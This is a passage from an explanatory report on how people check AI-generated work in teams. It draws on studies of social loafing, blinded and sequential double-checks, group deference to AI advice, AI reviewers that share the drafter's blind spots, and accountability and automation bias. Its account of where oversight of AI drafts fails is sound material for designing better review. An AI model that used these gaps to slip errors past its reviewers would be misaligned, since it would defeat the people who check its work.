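The effect of a 25% drop in each partner's detection rate depends on the share of failures people find when working alone. At the 70% used in the illustration, a pair would still find more than one person alone if the partners' misses were independent. If people working alone found about 89% of failures, the same drop would cancel the pair's advantage even with independent misses, because each partner would find 67% and the pair would find 89%. The 25% figure alone is therefore not enough to determine how much of the lost advantage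 came from lower effort and how much from shared blind spots.

When partners expected individual feedback, each checked about as much and found about as many failures as a person working alone, and together they did better than one person. Having a partner therefore doesn't necessarily make people careless, at least when each person's own work will be seen.

One explanation comes from Karau and Williams, who argued in 1993 that people work hard on a shared task only to the extent that they expect their effort to produce a result they value. When a team is evaluated as a whole, having a partner lowers r, the chance that nobody else would catch the error, so each person has less reason to check. Individual feedback gives people a reason to find an error even if their partner will find it too.

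Whether the analyst checks can depend on whether she is penalised for the team's misses or her own. Suppose, as before, that an undetected error means 5 hours of rework for her and a penalty equivalent to 15 hours, and that she thinks there is a 50% chance that the second analyst would catch it. If she is penalised only when the whole team misses the error, her one-hour check is again worth only 0.8 hours, so she skips it. If the director instead penalises her for missing it herself, whatever her colleague finds, the check is worth 0.1 × 0.8 × (0.5 × 5 + 15) = 1.4 hours, so she does it. These numbers are also invented, and the participants in Berlin expected feedback rather than a penalty.

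The Berlin design isolates well how people behave when they know somebody else is watching the same system. It is much less informative about ordinary teamwork because the partners barely interacted. They could not ask each other about an odd reading, divide the checks between them or notice that the other had stopped checking. Both also had the same training, whereas an engineer and an analyst might catch different errors. They worked at the same time, so the results may not hold when one person checks after another.

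Letting partners work together may not help them catch more errors. *Independent versus collaborative double-checking for errors on a simulated rail control task* (McMullan, Aryal and colleagues, 2025) reports that 198 people in pairs identified misrouted trains more accurately when they checked independently than when they checked collaboratively. The study report mentions no AI system and no comparison with one person, so the finding bears on how to organise two checkers rather than whether to have them.

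Results from the flight simulator and the chemical plant apply only partly to a team that uses an AI agent. In both simulations, the automated system produced short messages that a person could check against instruments in seconds. A launch brief contains many claims, some of which take an hour to check. People may be more tempted to leave checking to a colleague when it takes longer, but neither set of experiments tested this.

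### When people discuss the AI's advice

Under the redundancy formula, an error is caught once one person finds it. In a meeting, that person also has to convince the others. If the second analyst suspects that 400,000 is too high but the agent's explanation persuades the other four members, the figure may stay in the brief.

*Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2023) compared 93 people working alone with 92 groups of two or three. Participants read profiles of criminal defendants, saw a prediction from COMPAS, and predicted whether each defendant would reoffend within two years. COMPAS is a commercial risk-scoring tool, not a language model, that several US states have used. It was correct for only 56.7% of the profiles from which the researchers drew the main tasks. Groups discussed each case in a chatroom and had to agree on an answer.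 Each participant could earn 40 cents for every correct prediction.

| | Individuals | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Final decision matched the AI's prediction | 60% | 73% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | 53% | 68% |
| Rejected the AI when it was right | 37% | 24% |
| Correct decisions | 55.3% | 57.8% |

Groups followed the AI more often than individuals did, whether it was right or wrong. These two effects roughly cancelled out, and the difference in accuracy was not significant. Over 100 cases at COMPAS's accuracy, groups would make about 7.4 more correct decisions by accepting good advice and about 6.5 fewer by accepting bad advice. If the tool had been right 90% of the time, the same behavior would have added 11.7 correct decisions and removed 1.5. Following the AI more often can therefore improve a group's results even though the group catches fewer of the AI's errors.

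Groups rejected 32% of the wrong predictions, compared with 47% for individuals. If each member independently had a 47% chance of objecting to a wrong prediction, at least one would object in 72% of cases in a pair and 85% in a group of three. Objections were probably not independent, since some cases would mislead nearly everyone. But the gap between these figures and 32% suggests that members never raised some objections or that the group dropped them during discussion.

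The chat logs contain examples of how this could happen. Some discussions began with a member agreeing with the AI, which gave the others a starting point. Members also cited the AI's prediction to support their own view, or used it to break a tie. One wrote, "Well I guess since we can't agree, let's just go with the machine." Other groups debated whether the AI was reliable, and some did not mention it.

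In an exploratory analysis, Chiang and colleagues found that groups followed the AI less often when their members differed more in how they weighed a defendant's race and charge. These groups were no better than more uniform groups at predicting who would reoffend, and may have rejected good advice as well as bad.

Group members also gave the AI more of the credit for correct decisions, and themselves less, than individuals did, even after the researchers adjusted for the number of parties sharing the credit. When a decision was wrong, the share of responsibility that people assigned to the AI in a survey did not differ significantly between groups and individuals.

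This experiment measures reliance more than checking. Participants could not look up whether a defendant had reoffended, and they were online workers rather than specialists. A launch team can check a figure against the industry survey, which should make a wrong figure easier to reject if somebody suggests checking.

A more recent experiment suggests the opposite. In *Humans in the Group, Computers in the Coop*, Natali, Marconi and colleagues (2026) gave master's students 19 logic puzzles and showed them answers from what looked like a GPT-style chatbot. The researchers had written the answers in advance and made six of them wrong, but kept the first nine correct to encourage the students to trust the system. Twenty-two students worked alone, and the rest worked in groups of four. Everyone first answered each puzzle privately.

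Final accuracy was 69% for individuals and 75–79% for groups, depending on whether the groups discussed a puzzle before or after seeing the AI's answer. Groups were also less likely than individuals to abandon a correct answer for a wrong one from the AI. However, there were only six or seven groups (the paper mentions six, but its error counts imply seven), and neither kind of group was significantly more accurate than the AI alone.

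Groups that talked before seeing the AI's answer were the least likely to be misled by it, but also more likely to keep a wrong answer when the AI had the right one. Natali and colleagues suggest that these groups had already settled on a view. They also had only one minute to consider the AI's answer, whereas groups that saw it first had two minutes to discuss it, so the differences could be due to the order, the extra time, or both.

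The conflict with the COMPAS experiment arises partly because the researchers counted errors differently. Chiang and colleagues counted every final decision that matched wrong advice, including cases where people would have made the same mistake unaided. Natali and colleagues counted only cases where people started with the correct answer and then gave it up. By a similar measure, the quiz teams in *AI, Take the Wheel* also seldom gave up correct answers.

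The tasks also differed. A student who has solved a logic puzzle can show the others why the AI's answer is wrong, but someone with a hunch about a defendant can't prove it, and the AI's prediction may look like the only neutral opinion. Answering privately first may also have helped the students, because they committed to a view before hearing from the AI or one another.

Discussion can therefore either correct wrong advice or spread it. The evidence that it corrects wrong advice comes from a handful of student groups and a scripted chatbot. A much larger, preregistered experiment found that discussion spread wrong advice, but it used an older kind of AI and questions nobody could look up. Until larger experiments use real language models and errors that people can verify, the most plausible reading is that discussion helps when at least one member can demonstrate the mistake. In the launch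 team, an analyst could do this by bringing the survey to the meeting, but not by only saying that 400,000 looks high.

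## Does it matter who checks first and what the second checker is shown?

It matters mainly if the second checker can see what the first one found. In laboratory experiments, people who checked second without that information worked about as hard as people who checked alone. Seeing a reliable partner's findings sometimes led people to search less or to overlook what the partner had missed. Even so, in four experiments on sequential checks (two by Cymek and Manzey, two by Cymek alone), two people together found more than one person did.

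### How an earlier check can change a later one

Suppose the company has its two analysts check the market section one after the other. The agent drafts the section, and the first analyst compares it with the industry survey and marks any errors. The second analyst then checks the same section, and the project lead corrects whatever either analyst marked.

The company has to decide whether the second analyst sees the first analyst's marks. His check is blinded if he gets a clean copy and nonblinded if he gets the marked one.

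The first analyst's marks save the second analyst effort, because he can confirm that a marked figure is wrong by looking up one number. They also direct his attention to the marked places, which helps him catch false alarms, or correct figures that she marked as wrong. But an error she missed has no mark, so he can find it only by searching the rest of the section himself.

He also learns from the marks how reliable she is. If every mark has been right for weeks and he has never found anything she missed, another full search will seem pointless. Suppose the draft has a 10% chance of containing an error and the first analyst catches 80% of errors, which leaves a 2% chance that an error remains. With the same 0.8 chance of finding it and the same 20-hour loss, his one-hour check saves him an expected 0.02 × 0.8 × 20 = 0.32 hours, so under the earlier rule for when a member checks, he skips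 it. The team would lose 100 hours to an error, so the check would still save the team an expected 1.6 hours. If he thought she caught only 30% of errors, the check would save him an expected 1.12 hours and he would do it.

In *Redundant systems influences on performance*, Conte and Jacobs (1997) studied people who checked a document for errors. According to Cymek, second checkers spent less time and missed more errors when the first checker was highly reliable, but not when the first checker was less reliable. A colleague's visible record may influence second checkers more than the colleague's reputation. Cymek also describes a simulated inspection of copper parts in which researchers told some second inspectors that their colleague was highly experienced. These inspectors found about as many flaws as those who were not told, perhaps because everyone could see that the colleague had missed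 a third of the flaws.

### Experiments with hidden and visible findings

In 2022, Cymek and Manzey ran two experiments on sequential checks, using a simulation of chemical production. Participants did three tasks at once, including checking the quality of chemicals, either alone or as the first or second member of a pair. When checkers could not see their partner's ratings, neither member of the pair reduced their effort. When second checkers could see the ratings of a highly reliable partner, they verified much less and found fewer defects, while first checkers kept up their effort. The second checkers did not put the effort they saved into the task that was theirs alone. In both experiments, pairs still checked more chemicals and found more defects than people working alone.

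Cymek then tested whether the same would happen when people had no other tasks to attend to. Participants searched simulated mammograms for the letter E, which stood for a sign of cancer, while ignoring the letter F. Each image was blurry except in a small window that participants moved with the mouse, so the software could record how much of the image they searched and for how long. Participants saw 320 images in four blocks, with nine targets in each block. They had no time limit, but a coloured frame indicated when they were slow.

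Some participants worked alone. Others believed they were the first or second inspector in a pair and that only the pair's combined result would count. Their computers were not connected, and Cymek combined their results afterwards. In the blinded experiment, second inspectors saw unmarked images. In the nonblinded experiment, they saw marks that supposedly came from their partner. Cymek had scripted these marks to cover every target in the first three blocks and none in the last.

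| | People | Area searched | Seconds per image | Targets found out of nine | False alarms in 320 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Blinded** | | | | | |
| Alone | 20 | 89% | 8.0 | 3.58 | 1.60 |
| First inspector | 19 | 89% | Similar | 4.47 | Similar |
| Second inspector | 21 | 87% | Similar | 4.10 | Similar |
| Pair combined | – | 98% | 15.3 | 6.38 | 3.00 |
| **Nonblinded** | | | | | |
| Alone | 19 | 89% | 7.6 | 3.21 | 1.58 |
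| First inspector | 19 | 91% | 8.9 | 4.00 | 3.84 |
| Second inspector | 19 | 87% | 7.0 | 3.05 | 0.42 |
| Pair combined | – | 98% | 16.0 | 6.06 | 4.28 |

"Similar" means not significantly different from people working alone. The target figures for the blinded experiment are averages per block. Those for the nonblinded experiment come from the last block, because it was the only one in which second inspectors could find targets that their partner had not marked.

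The blinded experiment showed no sign of social loafing. The pairs found 71% of the targets, more than the 64% that two people would find between them if each independently found 40%.

When the marks were visible, second inspectors spent significantly less time on each image than first inspectors. But they did not differ significantly from people working alone in time, area or targets found, so it isn't clear that the marks made them loaf. Part of the gap arose because first inspectors took longer than people working alone, though that difference was not quite significant (p = 0.072). First inspectors may have tried harder because they knew a colleague would see their work. The 19 people in each group may have been too few to detect a moderate drop in the second inspectors' effort.

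Second inspectors who saw marks raised far fewer false alarms than anyone else. The scripted marks contained no false alarms, so this result doesn't show whether second inspectors would have removed a colleague's.

In both experiments, pairs found significantly more targets than individuals. They also used about twice as much working time, raised more false alarms and still missed about a third of the targets. Seeing the first inspector's marks made little difference to the pair's total. Cymek suggests that people loafed more in the chemical simulation because they had other work to do. If so, loafing is a greater risk for a busy analyst who reads an approved market section between meetings than for someone whose only job is to inspect it.

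The scripted partner was also much better than real first inspectors, who found fewer than half of the targets. A second inspector who noticed that the first was missing so many might search harder. Evidence from real screening suggests that blinding helps slightly. In a Dutch breast-screening study that Cymek cites, second readers found slightly more cancers when they were blinded to the first reader's result, but they also raised slightly more false alarms.

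### Inspecting after a robot

In *Lean back or lean in?* (2023), Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch replaced the first inspector with a machine. Forty-two students looked for cracks, scratches and soldering faults in 320 pictures of circuit boards, again by moving a small window over blurry images. One group worked alone. The other checked boards after an industrial robot arm, which held a webcam over each board and seemed to mark the defects. The researchers had actually scripted its marks.

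Each of the four blocks contained 24 defects. The robot marked all of them in the first three blocks but only 19 in the last. Any difference in finding unmarked defects could therefore appear only in the last quarter of the session, after about an hour of searching. Of the five unmarked defects, people working alone found an average of 4.23 (85%) and people working after the robot found 3.30 (66%).

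This problem was not visible in the students' effort. Both groups searched around 90% of each board and took about the same time. Both strongly agreed that they had put in a lot of effort, done a very good job and felt responsible for the task. The researchers suggest that students in the robot group kept moving the window over the boards but paid less attention to what it revealed. A company that logs how long reviewers spend on AI drafts could miss the same problem.

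A difference in practice could also explain the result. People who worked alone had spent an hour looking for defects themselves, while the robot group had seen only defects that were already marked. Earlier research on visual search shows that people tend to miss things they rarely find, so the robot group could have missed more defects even if they were trying just as hard. The evidence is also weaker than the reported p-value of 0.029 suggests, because the test statistic (Z = −1.83) corresponds to about 0.07 on a two-sided test.

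Second inspectors in Cymek's mammogram experiment did not fall behind in the same way when their partner failed. This may be partly because the partner's marks disappeared altogether in the last block, and the second inspectors then searched as large an area as before or a slightly larger one. The robot missed five defects but still marked 19, so nothing looked unusual. If an AI agent correctly flags several doubtful figures in the launch brief but does not flag the 400,000, its failure will look more like the robot's.

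### Double-checks on hospital wards

A study at a children's hospital in Sydney examined blinded checks under ordinary working conditions. In 2016, observers followed 298 nurses as they gave 5,140 doses of medicine to 1,523 patients. For most medicines, hospital policy required two nurses to check the dose independently, without telling each other details such as the drug's name. The observers noted whether the nurses did this or one primed the other by sharing such details. A reviewer then compared each dose with the patient's chart, without knowing how the nurses had checked it.

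| | Double-check required | Double-check optional |
|---|---|---|
| Doses | 3,563 | 1,577 |
| Independent double-check | 36 | 7 |
| Primed double-check | 3,296 | 409 |
| No double-check, or an incomplete one | 231 | 1,161 |
| Errors per 100 doses with a double-check | 72 | 29 |
| Errors per 100 doses without one | 71 | 37 |

The nurses nearly always double-checked when the policy required it, but only 1% of the required checks were independent. Compulsory double-checking had no significant association with errors (odds ratio 0.89, 95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.21). When double-checking was optional, the odds of an error were 29% lower for doses that two nurses had checked.

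These results come almost entirely from primed checks. The study included only 43 independent checks, too few to show whether they work better than primed ones. The study was also observational. Nurses may have asked for an optional check when they had a specific doubt, which would have given the second nurse something definite to look for. Less experienced nurses and nurses who were not multitasking asked for these checks more often. The analysis adjusted for both factors, but other differences between the doses could remain.

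The finding still fits the laboratory evidence that a second check is less useful when the person doing it is busy and already has the answer. It also shows how hard it is to keep the two checks independent. The second nurse spent an average of 6.4 minutes on each check, or 107 hours per 1,000 doses, and telling a colleague the answer is an easy way to save time.

Second checkers sometimes miss an error even when they review the step that contains it. *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* reports 29 errors that nurses could have stopped when they double-checked the dose, but all 29 reached the simulated patient. In 14 of these cases, the nurses discussed the incorrect step without noticing the mistake.

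Wider research has not settled this question. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, a systematic review of 13 studies, found too little evidence to conclude that double-checking beats single checking, and only three of the studies separated independent checks from primed ones. According to *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking*, a record of a completed double-check doesn't prove that the second nurse checked independently. Similarly, a tick beside "reviewed by a human" on an AI draft doesn't prove that the reviewer checked it independently.

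### When AI drafts and a person checks

A person who reviews an AI draft is in much the same position as the primed nurse, because the draft contains the answer they are supposed to check. The analyst can look up the market size in the survey and write it down before she opens the draft market section. This is practical for a few important figures but not for every sentence.

*(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (2026) describes a workflow for AI-assisted social science in which researchers must, at several points, make a decision before they can see the estimates that depend on it. This prevents a convenient result from influencing their choice. The paper argues that such a workflow can reduce failures, but its evidence does not include how long people spent on these decisions or what information they considered.

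An experiment on learning found no benefit from looking at the evidence before the AI's answer. In *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026), 552 US adults practised judging ten health claims. Some saw an AI system's answer first, some started with the evidence and others practised with sources. After about eight days, 474 of them judged 16 new claims without AI answers. People who had started with the evidence did no better than people who had seen the answer first, and may have done slightly worse (odds ratio 0.79, p = 0.052). Because the AI's answers were always correct, the study can't show whether looking at evidence first helps people catch an AI system's mistakes.

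Telling reviewers that a draft came from AI is simpler than changing the order. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026) tracked people's eyes while they reviewed code with planted faults. Some reviewers saw parts of the code with a label naming a fictional AI tool, while others saw the same parts without it. Reviewers spent more time on the labelled code but did not scrutinize it more closely. Like the circuit-board experiment, this is a reason not to treat time spent as a measure of checking.

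### When an AI reviewer goes first

An AI reviewer can save people time by deciding which work they need to see. In *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026), a verifier examines each AI answer. If an answer passes within a set number of rounds, the system releases it; otherwise, a person takes over. To choose how strict the release rule should be, the organisation has experts rate pilot answers that the system would have released. The aim is to keep the error rate among released answers below a limit α, with a probability of at most δ of choosing a rule that breaks this limit.

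Suppose the company is considering only one rule and sets both α and δ at 5%. It could accept the rule after 59 correct pilot answers in a row, because the chance of such a run would be 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8%, if the true error rate were 5%. It would need more answers if any were wrong or if it compared several rules. The guarantee covers how often released answers are wrong, not how much harm they do, and it may fail if later tasks differ from the pilot.

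An AI reviewer can also set the order in which people check items. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026) corrects two datasets that pair English sentences with formal logic this way. People first inspect items for which the AI reviewer gave no readable verdict, then those it was unsure about or rejected, and check approved items only if they have time. This is efficient because approved items are the most likely to be correct, but it also means people are least likely to see any errors among them.

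AI reviewers raise false alarms too. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) warns that language models may reject correct code as well as accept faulty code when they have no tests to run. Suppose that 5 of 100 market sections contain an error, and an AI reviewer flags 80% of the faulty sections and 20% of the sound ones. It flags 23 sections, of which only four are faulty. The analyst may stop taking the flags seriously once she learns that most are wrong. The fifth error is among the 77 sections that the AI approved. She might find it if she were given a random sample of those sections to check without being told that the AI had approved them.

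An AI reviewer may be influenced by earlier verdicts. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) examined an AI system that judged several criticisms of a scientific paper in one conversation. On one paper, it rated three similar criticisms as significant with nearly identical reasoning, while experts consistently rated them as only marginally significant. The system seems to have applied its first judgement to the later items. Hiding earlier verdicts from software is easier than hiding them from colleagues, because the company can start a new session for each item.

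### When the person goes first

If the analyst checks the draft and records her findings before an AI reviewer comments, the reviewer cannot influence her initial search. She still has to do a full check, so this order adds a second opinion but does not save her time. She may also defend her first view against a correct objection. In a logic-puzzle experiment by Natali and colleagues, groups that talked before seeing the AI's answer were more likely to do this.

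*Towards a new paradigm of scientific discovery with socialized artificial intelligence* (2026) proposes a pilot with a similar order. Fifty students would each review four manuscripts and lock their initial reviews before receiving feedback from either a person or an AI system. Comparing the initial and final reviews could show how people respond to the feedback, but not whether reviewing before seeing feedback is better, because every student would do so.

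The laboratory experiments are some evidence that people won't relax just because another check will follow. First inspectors did not loaf in any of the four experiments with pairs. But they believed the second inspector was a person, and the analyst may care less about how an AI reviewer judges her work.

### Do AI drafters and AI reviewers miss the same errors?

A second AI system adds little if it overlooks the mistakes the drafter made. Suppose the drafter and the reviewer each miss 30% of errors and the correlation between their misses is 0.3. Under the overlap formula used earlier for two analysts, the reviewer misses 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 51% of the errors the drafter missed. Its 70% detection rate on errors in general therefore overstates its usefulness for checking this drafter's work.

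*When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) is an experiment on this problem. Claude Opus 4.6, a model from Anthropic, generated 30 pieces of work, each with five planted defects, such as factual errors or missing functions. The same model then reviewed the work, sometimes in the session that had produced it, and models from other developers reviewed it too. This design holds the work constant, but it can't separate a reviewer's independence from its ability. A different model might find more defects because it has different blind spots or because it is a better reviewer. Planted defects may also be easier or harder to see than a model's unintentional mistakes.

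It also matters how the reviewer acts on what it finds. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) has one model write a program and another revise it, then measures whether the final program is correct. It counts the reviewer's fixes separately from its regressions, where it breaks a program that worked. For example, if the writer gets 80 of 100 programs right, and the reviewer fixes eight of the 20 faulty ones but breaks five of the 80 correct ones, the total rises only to 83. A team that counted only the fixes would overestimate the gain as eight programs instead of three.

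Two models can also agree on a wrong answer because neither has the right information. If the drafter misread the survey and the reviewer sees only the draft, even a very capable reviewer may be unable to tell that 400,000 should be 40,000. Giving the reviewer the survey may help more than switching models.

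## Does making one person answerable lead to better checking?

Making one person answerable can lead to better checking, but the result depends on when people learn that they must answer, to whom and for what. Students in a flight simulator checked an automated aid more and made fewer errors when they had to answer for their accuracy or their overall performance. Making professional pilots accountable had no significant effect. People who chose job applicants with an AI-based dashboard did not check more or choose better after reading that the decision was their responsibility.

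Suppose the director tells the analyst, before she opens the agent's draft, that she will have to explain how she knows the market figure is right. She now pays attention to a number she might have skimmed, and she opens the industry survey so that she has something to show the director. She may also look for evidence against the figure in case the director has found some. She may be more willing to contradict the agent too, because accepting a fluent draft normally takes no explanation, but now she has to justify the figure even if she accepts it.

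This conversation raises L in the earlier rule for when a member checks, because an error now means an uncomfortable meeting for the analyst as well as the rework. She also has less reason to leave the error for a colleague to catch, because she must answer for her own check, like the Berlin partners who expected individual feedback.

Some evidence for these effects comes from research that did not involve automation. Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, describes experiments from the 1980s by the psychologist Philip Tetlock in which people who expected to justify their judgements gave less weight to the first information they received. An AI draft is often the first information a reviewer gets, so the same effect would be useful in checking it.

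### When having to explain helps and when it backfires

*Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviewed experiments on when accountability reduces biases, when it has no effect and when it makes them worse. According to Wilkins's summary of the review, accountability usually helped most when people learned about it before they decided and did not know the views of the person they would answer to. Tetlock later told Government Executive (2017), a magazine for US federal managers, that for accountability to help, people must also respect that person and feel no pressure to justify what they have already said or done. He added that most forms of accountability do not improve judgement.

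An earlier experiment helps to explain why the conditions are so narrow. Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, distinguished three ways in which people cope with having to answer to someone:

- If they know what the audience thinks and have not committed themselves, they tend to adopt a view the audience will accept.
- If they don't know what the audience thinks, they tend to consider more sides of the question and anticipate objections.
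- If they have already committed themselves, they tend to look for reasons why they were right.

The analyst could do any of these. If the director has been telling everyone that the market is huge, 400,000 is easy to defend and the analyst has little reason to open the survey. If the director hasn't given a view, the analyst has to prepare for questions from either side. If the director asks only after the brief has gone to the board, the analyst may spend the afternoon finding reasons why 400,000 was a reasonable estimate.

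Conformity also appears among professionals. In *Do the Right Thing* (1999), staff from several advertising agencies took part in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Accountability could lead them to emphasise information that was acceptable to the people they felt answerable to, rather than the most accurate information.

Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla argue in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions* that people under greater accountability often make more effort and better decisions, but that anticipating a third party's preferences can make some decisions worse. With an AI system, the answer the third party finds acceptable may be whatever the system recommends. If the director trusts the agent, the analyst can safely explain a wrong figure by saying that the agent calculated it, but she would find it hard to explain overruling the agent and being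 wrong. Making her answerable could then lead her to follow the agent more closely.

As Wilkins points out, most employees know roughly what their boss thinks, so the laboratory condition that worked best is hard to reproduce at work. The director can partly reproduce it by announcing the question early and withholding her estimate until the analyst has answered.

### Students and pilots with an automated aid

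Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested accountability with a simulated flight task in 2000. They understood accountability as pressure to consider more information and to combine it in more complex ways. *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023) reports that participants who had to answer for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions verified the automated aid's recommendations more and showed less automation bias.

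The effect of accountability probably depends on what the students had to answer for. Accuracy and overall performance both cover the events that the automated aid could get wrong. In a flight task like Skitka's, a student who had to answer only for steering would have a reason to watch the moving target instead, and might check the gauges less. Similarly, a director who asks the analyst only whether the brief will be ready by Friday is holding the analyst accountable for speed.

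A smaller experiment supports the same conclusion but reveals less about how accountability works. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students identified targets in a simulated combat task with help from an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more errors, but this difference disappeared among those the researchers held accountable. Identification errors alone can't show whether the accountable students checked the aid's advice more carefully or simply followed it less often.

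The researchers who ran the student flight experiment also tested professional pilots on simulated flights in modern computerised cockpits. Assigning accountability had no significant effect on the pilots' performance. But pilots who reported feeling accountable for their performance and for how they used the automation were more likely to double-check it against other instruments, and they made fewer errors.

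The pilot result is consistent with the view that felt accountability is what matters, and that an instruction works only if it produces that feeling, but it can't establish this. The researchers randomly assigned the instructions, not the feeling, so the pilots who felt accountable may have differed from the others in other ways. Conscientiousness, experience or training could make a pilot both feel accountable and check the instruments, without the feeling causing the checking. The checking may also come first, because a pilot who has just compared the instruments with care has good grounds for describing himself as accountable. And since the researchers made the comparison after seeing that the planned one had failed, it is weaker evidence than a prediction that came true.

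*Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) and *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (Burdick, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) both cover students and pilots. Both describe the benefit of accountability among people who *perceived* themselves as accountable, which is different from claiming that a manager can produce that benefit by assigning accountability.

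Assigning accountability seemed to work on students but not on pilots, perhaps because pilots already answer to an airline, a regulator and their passengers, so a researcher's instruction may have added little. The psychology students had no such obligations for the simulated gauges in their task. If this is right, a new accountability rule would improve checking more for a junior employee who has never had to explain an AI draft than for a lawyer who already signs her work. Nobody seems to have tested that comparison directly, and the difference between students and pilots could also come from their tasks.

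Asking people how accountable they feel is an uncertain way to measure accountability. Wilkins had 40 people manage resources with an automated partner. Half expected an interview afterwards, while the other half believed the researchers were not collecting data. The two groups shared different amounts and had different scores, but did not differ significantly in how prepared they felt to justify their decisions. The experiment did not measure error checking, and it can't separate the effect of expecting an interview from the effect of knowing that somebody was recording the game.

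### Answering for the method or for the result

A director can ask the analyst how she checked the market section, which is process accountability, or whether the figure turned out to be right, which is outcome accountability. In either case, it matters who is asking. In *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, Tetlock and Mellers (2011) note that intelligence analysts' superiors can also differ in how well they tolerate dissent and how strongly they react to failure.

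When errors are rare, outcome accountability can't quickly distinguish analysts who check from those who don't. At the earlier rates, a 10% chance of an error and an 80% chance of finding it, an analyst who always checks lets an error through 2% of the time, and one who never checks does so 10% of the time. After one launch, a director who looks only at results will be satisfied with 90% of the analysts who never opened the survey. After ten launches, the analyst who checks has an 82% chance of a clean record, compared with 35% for the one who doesn't. The director can then start to tell them apart, provided that errors are discovered and the director can trace them.

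Process accountability can work from the first launch. In the sequential workflow, the analyst skipped a one-hour check because it was worth only 0.8 hours to her. Suppose the director picks one section in ten at random and asks to see the survey page behind each main figure. If the analyst has not checked a section that is picked, she receives a penalty equivalent to 5 hours. This adds 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 hours to the value of checking, for a total of 1.3 hours, so she checks. The added half hour is the same whether or not the section contains an error.

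That is also a weakness. Suppose a better agent makes errors in only 1% of sections. The old reasons for checking are now worth 0.08 hours to the analyst, but the director can still make her check by asking about one section in five, which adds a full hour to that value. At this error rate, an hour of checking saves the whole team only 0.01 × 0.8 × 100 = 0.8 hours, even if nobody else would catch the error, so the director would be enforcing a check that takes more time than it saves.

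Process accountability therefore suits work where errors are rare or slow to surface and people already know a good method, such as comparing a figure with its source. Outcome accountability suits frequently repeated work with quick results, especially if nobody knows the best method in advance. A weekly sales forecaster could get better results by abandoning the approved procedure, but not if the director insists on it. For the market section, the director would learn more from the survey page than from the first year's sales, which also depend on price, advertising and luck.

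Laboratory research has tended to favour process accountability. Kupfer and colleagues cite earlier findings that people performed better when responsible for how they reached a decision, but not when responsible for the result. The chapter *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* reviews the experiments that favour process accountability, but also points to blind spots in that research. In the dissertation *Hour of Judgment*, Sluga treats it as an open question whether the better form of accountability depends on the task, and compares several tasks, including learning from multiple clues, solving puzzles that need a sudden insight and making lending decisions.

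Explanations after the fact are a poor record of how people reached a decision. In the experiment with professional pilots, when participants described how they had decided, they were likely to "remember" expected cues that had not been present. An analyst who sincerely recalls looking at the survey may likewise be wrong, so the director has a reason to ask for the page rather than an account of the check.

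### What recruiters did when told they were responsible

Kupfer and colleagues examined accountability in a task much closer to office work. Ninety-three people, 90% of them full-time students, played human resources staff choosing applicants for two jobs, head of marketing and manager of a psychosocial facility. For each job, they had up to ten minutes to pick the best five of ten applicants, using a dashboard that showed ratings of how suitable each one was.

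The researchers built the dashboard and put three errors into each task. The dashboard overrated two applicants who lacked an essential requirement and underrated a third because it did not recognise an Austrian academic title. The first screen gave only an overview, so participants had to open an applicant's profile to find the errors. The profile led to further pages on education, abilities and personality. Participants could also read a transcript of the applicant's conversation with a chatbot.

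Before they started, everyone read how the dashboard worked. One group read nothing more. A second group also read that similar systems had made errors and that it was essential to check the dashboard's assessment against all the relevant information. The third group read that European data protection law obliged them to verify the assessment, that they were responsible for the decision, and that they would answer questions about their reasoning afterwards. This instruction combined responsibility with expected accountability, although the researchers never asked participants to explain their reasoning.

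| | Basic information | Warning about errors | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 28 | 33 | 32 |
| Detail pages opened, first job | 8.3 | 15.2 | 10.5 |
| Chatbot pages opened, second job | 1.2 | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| Suitable applicants chosen out of five, first job | 4.10 | 4.39 | 4.16 |
| Suitable applicants chosen out of five, second job | 4.46 | 4.39 | 4.19 |
| Own rating of decisions, out of five | 3.72 | 4.26 | 4.16 |

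People who read the warning checked more on some measures. They opened significantly more detail pages for the first job and spent more time on the chatbot transcripts for the second. But they did not choose significantly better applicants. People who read about their responsibility did not differ significantly from the first group in checking or in choices.

This may be partly because the warned group's extra reading for the second job was of the chatbot transcripts, while the errors were visible only in the profiles. The warning told people to check everything but didn't say where the dashboard tended to go wrong. The warned group still rated their own decisions significantly higher than the first group rated theirs, so a manager who relied on these ratings would have been misled.

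The task also left little room for improvement, because every group chose more than four of the five suitable applicants. Across all participants, those who opened more detail pages chose better, with correlations of 0.49 for the first job and 0.34 for the second. This suggests that checking was useful, but it has the same limitation as the pilots' reports, because careful people may open more pages and also judge applicants better for other reasons.

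The experiment does not rule out an effect of responsibility. For detail pages in the first task, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the responsibility group and the first group runs from about 4 fewer pages to 8 more, which includes an effect as large as that of the warning, about 7 pages. Participants may also have felt evaluated simply because they were in an experiment, which would have reduced the contrast between the groups.

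The researchers checked whether the instruction had worked. The responsibility group agreed more strongly than the first group that they had checked the dashboard because they felt responsible under data protection law (3.5 out of 5, compared with 2.6). But only the responsibility group had read about that law, so they may have agreed more partly because they recognised the wording. The result also does not show that they expected an uncomfortable conversation if they chose badly.

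The results from Skitka's earlier students suggest that people don't always check a system they doubt. Those who used the aid thought its recommendations were right only about 82% of the time, below the true 94%, yet they followed most of the wrong ones. People who already underestimate a system may need a reason to look at a particular instrument at the right time more than another general warning.

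### Paying for accuracy and adding work to a correction

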